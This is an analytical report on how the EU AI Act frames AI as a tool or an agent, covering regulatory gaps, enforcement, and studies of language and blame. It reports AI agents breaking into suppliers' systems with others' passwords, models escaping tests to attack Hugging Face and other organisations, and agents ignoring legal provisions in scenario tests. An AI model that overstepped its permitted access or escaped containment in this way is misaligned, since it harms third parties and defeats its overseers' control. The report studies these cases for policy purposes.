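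Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the code's safeguards will work well on agents. A filter can block a request for instructions to build a weapon, but it is less useful when harm comes from a long series of steps that each look harmless. Opening a login page and typing a password are ordinary steps, but they were a break-in because the password belonged to someone else.

### Escapes during testing

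The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. This exemption is sensible for a tool, which rarely harms outsiders until somebody sells or uses it, but much less so for a machine that can leave the laboratory by itself. If the American developer's staff had set the hinge order as a test, and the model had escaped and entered the same supplier's system, the supplier would have suffered the same loss but the Act might not have applied.

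Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on AI models, had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered topics including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

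In a further request in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their precautions, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

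Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it a stretch to say that an agent which escapes from a test has been "put into service". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both remarks and an unnamed Commission official's reply. The official accepted that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it could once an escaped model affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

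The law partly supports each side. The exemption is broad, and although it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, the Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which does not fit an accident well. But developers of models with systemic risk must reduce risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The Commission told Soares that these duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The Commission has already acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after an escape in May, when models in a test interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software.

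The Hugging Face case may depend more simply on whether the two models were already on the EU market. The lawyers argue that they weren't, but The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* describes one of them as OpenAI's flagship, Sol, which developers were ranking against rivals that same month. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption would help OpenAI much less.

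Scannell's interpretation seems better for an unreleased model, because under the Act a company becomes a model's provider only by putting it on the market or into service. The Commission's interpretation seems better for a model already on sale. Bloomberg's sources mentioned another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could then punish poor precautions without having to argue that an agent had put itself on the market.

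The official's position is awkward because it would let the AI Office act against a company whose model escaped, but not against one with equally weak containment whose model happened not to escape. The Commission compares an escaped model to a virus escaping from a laboratory, but this comparison supports stricter rules than the official described, since authorities inspect laboratories that handle dangerous viruses before any escape.

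Remedies are another difficulty. The AI Office can restrict or recall a model, but Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut that model down and now uses another. Pandit wants regulators to specify precautions, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

### Where the two papers differ

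Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that a law designed for conventional AI can be ill-suited to agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system but that complying is hard. These conclusions are compatible, since Gardhouse and colleagues also accept that most agents are AI systems, and both papers treat an agent's behaviour after release as a central difficulty.

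The contrast comes partly from the papers' different purposes. Gardhouse and colleagues assess whether the Act would govern agents well. Nannini and colleagues explain to companies, in twelve steps, how to comply with the Act and eight other sets of EU rules, including those on personal data and the security of connected products. They tell companies to start with a complete inventory of what the agent does to the outside world, where its data go, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. This is good advice for the software company, because an inventory that included "logs in to suppliers' systems" might have prompted someone to ask which passwords the agent would use.

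The real disagreement is about agents whose behaviour drifts after release in ways nobody can trace, for example because they store notes and adjust to feedback. Gardhouse and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the Act, because its requirements assume a fairly stable product, while Nannini and colleagues treat it as a defect in the agent. They find that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements", so no company could lawfully sell them for high-risk uses once those requirements apply.

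Nannini and colleagues have the better argument on high-risk uses. If nobody can trace why a recruitment agent now rejects people it would have accepted last year, keeping it off the market is reasonable, and the rule needs no rewriting. But the argument doesn't cover the hinge agent, because its provider can keep it out of the high-risk class, and then the essential requirements don't apply however much it drifts. The criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues holds in that case, because the Act selects systems by purpose and the danger came from the agent's behaviour.

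Nannini and colleagues finished their paper in April 2026, before the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems and before the attack on Hugging Face. In a footnote, they call a system that changes its own goals without outside control "the domain of science fiction". They may still be right, since in the attack OpenAI's agents seem to have been pursuing a goal connected with their test. But the attack showed that agents can do serious harm without choosing new goals.

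### How much the tool framing explains

The tool framing accounts for only some of the Act's gaps.

| Gap | Main cause | Would an agent framing close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing is not a high-risk use | Classification by purpose | Yes, if the law also classified systems by permissions and autonomy |
| Most testing is exempt | Product rules that start with sale or use | Probably |
| Deployers have light duties | A choice about which companies to burden | No |
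| High-risk duties do not apply yet | Postponement | No |
| Companies mostly assess themselves | Reliance on industry | No |
| Officials can check few of the companies' claims | Staff and access | No |

According to the European Commission's help desk, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then they cover neither agents nor systems that are plainly tools, such as CV filters. The duties on models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until August 2026, as Tech Policy Press notes, by which time Hugging Face had already been attacked.

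The EU AI Act's age only partly explains why it regulates AI as a product. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before companies sold the kind of AI agents available today. But the Commission's own 2018 definition had already described AI systems as taking actions, so its officials had the idea of an agent available when they wrote the law.

Reliance on industry matters for any kind of AI. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The technical standards for high-risk systems were mostly still confidential drafts when Nannini and colleagues wrote. The Future Society, a think tank, said those standards would "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". These critics are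 not fully independent of one another, because The Future Society also helped write the open letter, and Gardhouse and Oueslati work there.

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Agence Europe counts 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff as working on AI safety. The office had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog". Calling AI an agent throughout the law would not have made Brussels any better informed.

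Delay, self-assessment and understaffing are therefore the main reasons the Act did so little about agents in 2026. The tool framing matters more for the gaps that will remain once every duty applies. In 2029 a provider could still sell an AI agent for purchasing, exclude high-risk uses, and have no duty under the high-risk rules to find out whether the agent breaks into suppliers' systems.

### Harm without an escape

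A law based on an agent framing would start with a system's autonomy and access to tools, so it would leave out risks from systems without them. Suppose a warehouse uses a simple statistical model to score its workers' speed, and managers dismiss those with the lowest scores. The model has no tools, takes no actions and will never escape human control, but it may unfairly give disabled workers lower scores, and the scoring keeps everyone under constant watch. The AI Act classifies the model as high-risk because of what the warehouse uses it for.

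The code of practice, part of the rules closest to the agent framing, always requires developers to assess four risks, and neither discrimination nor surveillance is among them. A press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that developers must address. But Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a risk to privacy, for instance, counts only if it comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect across the EU and can spread. Monitoring by one employer would therefore not count.

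As with autonomous weapons, describing what the machine did can hide who chose to use it. "The agent broke into the supplier's system" is accurate, but it leaves out the employee who set the deadline and the managers who let software choose suppliers without deciding what it must not do. Deployers' duties are already the lightest in the Act, so they are easy to neglect.

One of these duties is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies, banks that score borrowers and certain other deployers must carry out before they first use a high-risk system. They must identify who the system will affect and how it could harm them. A laboratory test of the model can't show this, because the effects depend on where the organisation uses the system and on whom. The duty applies from December 2027, and Uuk notes that the Commission is taking comments on a template until 15 January 2027.

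The EU began enforcing its rules on loss of control more than a year before most of its rules on recruiters, lenders and the police apply. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, months before the break-ins, so fear of runaway agents doesn't explain this order. Competition for regulators' attention is a more plausible explanation. On 9 October 2026 the Commission's scientific panel on AI held a special meeting about loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself. However, national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and they need not share the AI Office's priorities.

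Agents can also commit the harms that the tool framing covers. Euronews' *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (2026) reports that Aithos, a Dutch non-profit, tested 12 models used in agents against six provisions of the Act, including those on exploiting people's vulnerabilities and inferring their emotions. Aithos used scenario-based questions, which are weaker evidence than behaviour at work, but agents still raise a legal problem. The Act bans the use of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If an agent meant only to schedule shifts began reading employees' moods from their webcams, the employer could argue that it had never used AI for that purpose.

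## Studies of the words and their effects

The tool framing explains only some of the AI Act's gaps, so it remains unclear how much wording influences the people who write laws. Researchers have counted definitions in policy documents, reviewed the metaphors in policy debates, and run experiments to test whether the way a story describes an AI system changes whom readers blame. All of this evidence about legislators is indirect, because the experiments tested ordinary people and documents don't show what their drafters were thinking.

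### Counting definitions

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, compared the definitions of AI in policy documents with those AI researchers prefer. They took 40 English-language documents, published between 2017 and 2019, from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch's inventory. Three coders sorted the definitions by whether they described AI as thinking or acting, and whether the standard was human behaviour or an ideal of rationality. Fifty-seven percent of the definitions compared AI with people. Fifteen of the 40 documents recommended policies on AI without defining it.

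AI researchers, by contrast, tended to prefer definitions that didn't compare AI with humans. In a survey of 98 researchers, only 18 wrote their own definition, and 72 percent of those used the ideal standard, which makes no such comparison. That is a tiny sample, but when a second survey gave 86 researchers four definitions to choose from, 65 percent again preferred one without the comparison.

This contrast differs from the one between agent and tool. The definitions researchers favour are often the more agent-like ones, because they describe AI as acting rationally towards a goal, which is what an agent does in Russell and Norvig's textbook. Krafft and colleagues group the European Commission's 2018 definition, in which AI takes actions with some autonomy, with those researchers favour. Among the definitions that compare AI with people, they quote one from a House of Commons committee,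 which called AI "a set of statistical tools and algorithms" for simulating human behaviour.

As a check, the team also searched for the word "human", which appeared in 62 percent of the policy definitions and 28 percent of the researchers' own. The coders' figure is more reliable, because a definition can mention humans without comparing AI to them. The OECD's 2019 definition, which Krafft and colleagues recommend, contains the phrase "human-defined objectives", so the search would have wrongly counted it as a comparison. The team liked the phrase because it made clear that an AI system's goals come from people, but the OECD deleted it in 2023.

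Krafft and colleagues worried that comparing AI with humans would draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. The worry had some basis. In their survey, 80 percent of researchers agreed that automated licence-plate readers are AI, but an earlier study of city governments had found that officials didn't think of them that way. A city that regulates "AI" could therefore overlook its own plate readers. Their concern about attention to hypothetical machines is less convincing now, because machines that evade control, which were hypothetical in 2019, were breaking into companies by 2026.

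The count is also limited evidence about legislators, because companies and campaign groups wrote some of the documents in the sample. Krafft and colleagues used documents because policymakers are harder to survey than researchers.

Nobody seems to have published a newer count of "tool", "agent" and "autonomous" in official texts, and the Helsinki analysis of British speeches didn't count the words. Sun and colleagues found in their literature review that most official definitions call AI a system, a term that fits both a tool and an agent. Exceptions include a 2019 Finnish government report, which covers systems that learn and decide "in almost the same manner as people", and a 2020 Ukrainian resolution, which calls AI an "organized set of information technologies".

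Any such count has to account for copying. If forty bills copy one model definition, a simple count treats one drafter's choice as forty separate choices. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), Tuan Pham and others at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University analysed 1,804 American bills on AI and automated decisions for reused text and for definitions that depend on one another.

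Reed (2025), in *Human like or a tool?*, proposes to compare the metaphors in the AI Act with those in the American act of 2020, and to ask how "human-like" and "tool" frames affect the treatment of accountability and liability. Reed presents this as research in progress and reports no results. The two acts follow different versions of the OECD's definition, so any difference between them may reflect the year of drafting more than a difference in outlook. The American act also has less reason to discuss liability, because it doesn't regulate companies.

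Studies of metaphor are hard to compare. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, complains that researchers usually invent categories to suit the text they are studying, and offers a standard list of 49 categories drawn from a database of 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies. Stone also warns against using laboratory findings loosely to claim that a political text affected its readers.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studies the hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach finds that the participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry and used stories about AI's past and future to argue for particular kinds of regulation. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley led the subcommittee, and the phrase "scheming behavior" in their 2025 bill suggests that they didn't take all their vocabulary from industry. Hearings show which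 descriptions legislators heard and repeated, but not whether a senator would have voted differently after hearing others.

### Metaphors and policy

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including "brain", "black box" and "the new electricity", and noted what each one emphasises to policymakers. He groups "agent" with analogies about how AI works. It draws attention to incentives, to the difficulty of controlling someone who acts on your behalf, and to surprises when many agents interact. He groups "tool", which draws attention to reliability and engineering, with analogies about how people relate to AI. This grouping implies that the two words describe different aspects of AI, which would make it less surprising that so many official texts use both.

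Maas also warns that treating AI as a product can mean overlooking risks that arise during development. An example is the argument over whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from tests.

One of the survey's historical cases involves an official preference for "tool". In the early 1950s, an anti-American campaign in the Soviet Union denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to regard computers as "tools to think with" rather than "thinking machines". Soviet research shifted towards managing large complex systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Meanwhile, the American military research agency DARPA ran a billion-dollar programme to build "machines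 that think". The two descriptions accompanied very different research policies, but the Soviet one also came with an ideological campaign, so the difference can't be due to the metaphor alone.

The case of "cyberspace" has a similar weakness. The US military spent more than a decade describing the internet as a domain of conflict, like land, sea, air and space. Maas argues that this description helped expand the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But an organisation that wanted a larger role would also have had good reason to choose that description.

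In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But a majority of the second group still preferred law and order. A change of metaphor might therefore decide a close vote, but it probably won't overcome a settled preference.

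### Experiments on blame

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested the words "tool" and "agent" most directly. They were inspired by a portrait that Christie's advertised as the creation of an algorithm and sold for $432,500 in 2018. The money went to the art collective that had chosen and printed the image, and none went to Robbie Barrat, the programmer whose code the collective had apparently reused.

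In the experiment's story, a technologist called Timmy writes image software, an artist called Alice works with it, and a curator called Casey takes one of the pictures to auction. The picture either sells for $400,000 or leads to a $400,000 fine for breaching copyright. Each participant read one of two descriptions of the software.

| | Tool version | Agent version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the software | ImageBrush | SARA |
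| What it does | "executes simple commands" | "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" |
| Who plans the picture | Alice | SARA, with "minor help" from an artist |
| Who adds a ghost to a news photograph | Alice, using ImageBrush | SARA |

The final sample was 320 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 7 and divided the money or the fine among the humans. People who read about SARA held the AI and the technologist more responsible, and the artist less. They divided the money in the same way, with less for Alice and more for Timmy. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.0004 for the AI's rating, which doesn't match its own test statistic. About 0.005 does, and that is still fairly strong evidence of a difference.)

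This finding counts against the common fear that calling AI an agent lets people escape responsibility, because responsibility moved from the person who used the software to the person who wrote it (roughly, from deployer to provider in the AI Act's terms). In MIT Sloan's *Study finds that humanizing artificial intelligence impacts credit and blame* (2020), Epstein nonetheless calls AI "simply a tool" and warns that describing it in human terms can "reduce and shift" people's accountability, though the results support "shift" much better than "reduce".

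These results may, however, reflect what Alice does rather than the wording. She plans the picture in one version and contributes very little in the other, so it is sensible to hold her less responsible in the second. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the software's behaviour from the human-like language. In a companion study, which was only correlational, all 127 participants read the same description of the software. Those who saw it as more human-like rated its responsibility at 4.75 on average, against 3.03 among the others. They also gave more responsibility to the technologist and to the people whose photographs the software used.

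No exact replication seems to have appeared. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), the closest later test, kept the facts the same and changed mainly the grammar. In both versions, a chatbot called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous cure for a cold, several people end up in hospital and one dies. In one, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

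The average ratings from the 122 students in the final sample were almost the same for the two versions. On a scale from 1 to 100, the company's responsibility averaged 72 in the agent version and 69 in the instrument version, and the AI's averaged about 50 and 49. Petersen and Almor point out that averages are a poor guide here because the answers were so unevenly spread. They used a statistical model that accounts for each student's experience with AI, and concluded that the agent wording lowered the company's responsibility and, among students with little experience, raised the AI's. This evidence is weak, since the company's average was slightly higher in the agent version. Both versions also end with families preparing to sue the company, which may have encouraged students to blame it.

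How researchers ask about blame also affects the answer. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave an AI system the name Tony, a hobby (playing the guitar) and the ability to make "intentional decisions". According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants who saw a more human-like mind in an AI blamed it more. They blamed the company less if they had to divide a fixed amount of blame, but not if they rated each party separately. Legislators can similarly make a court split the damages between parties or make each party liable for the whole sum, in which case blaming one party does not reduce the victim's compensation.

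An AI's actions may affect how much people blame it more than the label it is given. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants held an AI assistant partly responsible even though most later described it as a tool. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used a story in which one party asks another to make money, and the second decides on its own to hack banks. Participants put more of the blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. If that holds generally, people will blame an agent that guesses a supplier's password even if it is legally a product.

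*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) reports two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which even apparently neutral terms for a system changed how complex people thought it was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

These experiments are more informative about jurors than about legislators. Jurors are ordinary people who hear two sides describe the same events in different words. None of the participants was doing a legislator's job, which involves working on a bill for months, hearing rival descriptions from lawyers and lobbyists, and knowing that the text will assign liability regardless of how readers feel. The experiments may also help politicians predict how voters will react, as Epstein and colleagues suggest.

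### Which word misleads?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told *The Daily Show* that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". He called it the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and said it might take power away from people. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) quotes this as an example of an error that is becoming dominant.

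Margaryan's argument depends on a demanding definition of agency, under which an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it. Margaryan argues that current machines can't do these things and that AI is therefore an advanced tool, which should stay under human control and serve human purposes. Margaryan also rejects the word "collaborator", because collaboration requires parties of similar standing. Describing AI as a rival, Margaryan argues, transfers agency from people to those who design and control the machines, although it appears to transfer it to the machines themselves.

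Harari and Margaryan are partly addressing different questions. Harari describes what AI does, while Margaryan describes what an agent has to be like, so the same software could meet one standard but not the other. Margaryan's claim about forethought has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The essay also moves too easily from the claim that AI is a tool to the claim that it should remain under human control. Most people would agree with the second claim, but calling AI a tool doesn't keep it under human control.

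The philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio made a more practical objection in 2017. As Krafft and colleagues summarise it, people hear "autonomy" and imagine machines with free will and interests of their own, while talk of "the system" hides the human choices and negotiations that go into designing and using it. Saying that the agent booked the wrong weekend in Lisbon, for instance, leaves out the people who let it pay unsupervised. Johnson and Verdicchio want descriptions that put these people in the foreground. A writer can name them and still call the software an agent, though the sentence will be longer.

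Defenders of the word "agent" reply that they use it in the textbook sense, which describes behaviour and implies neither a mind nor blame. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Russell and Norvig's remark that "An agent is just something that acts". The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes a little further and calls AI "agency without intelligence", according to *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*. On this view, Harari's claim that AI acts is compatible with Margaryan's claim that it has no mind.

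This reply shows that "agent" can be accurate, but not that people will understand it correctly. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that language useful among researchers can mislead once it enters public debate. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) makes a similar case about regulation, with the AI Act as its main example. It argues that words like "learning", "memory" and "trust", which come from the study of beings with bodies and inner lives, lead regulators to plan for an entity that doesn't exist. The paper is a conceptual analysis without data, so it identifies mistakes drafters could make but doesn't establish that any drafter made them.

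The risk of misunderstanding the word "agent" is real and older than AI. In 1897 the English judge Lord Herschell complained that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused". Drafters can address the risk by defining the word and stating who is responsible, as the American model law of 1999 did for "electronic agents". Someone who reads that law may still imagine that the program has a mind, but can't conclude that nobody has to pay. The word "tool" needs a safeguard too, such as a duty to test what the software does when nobody is directing it, because calling software a tool gives no one a reason to check.
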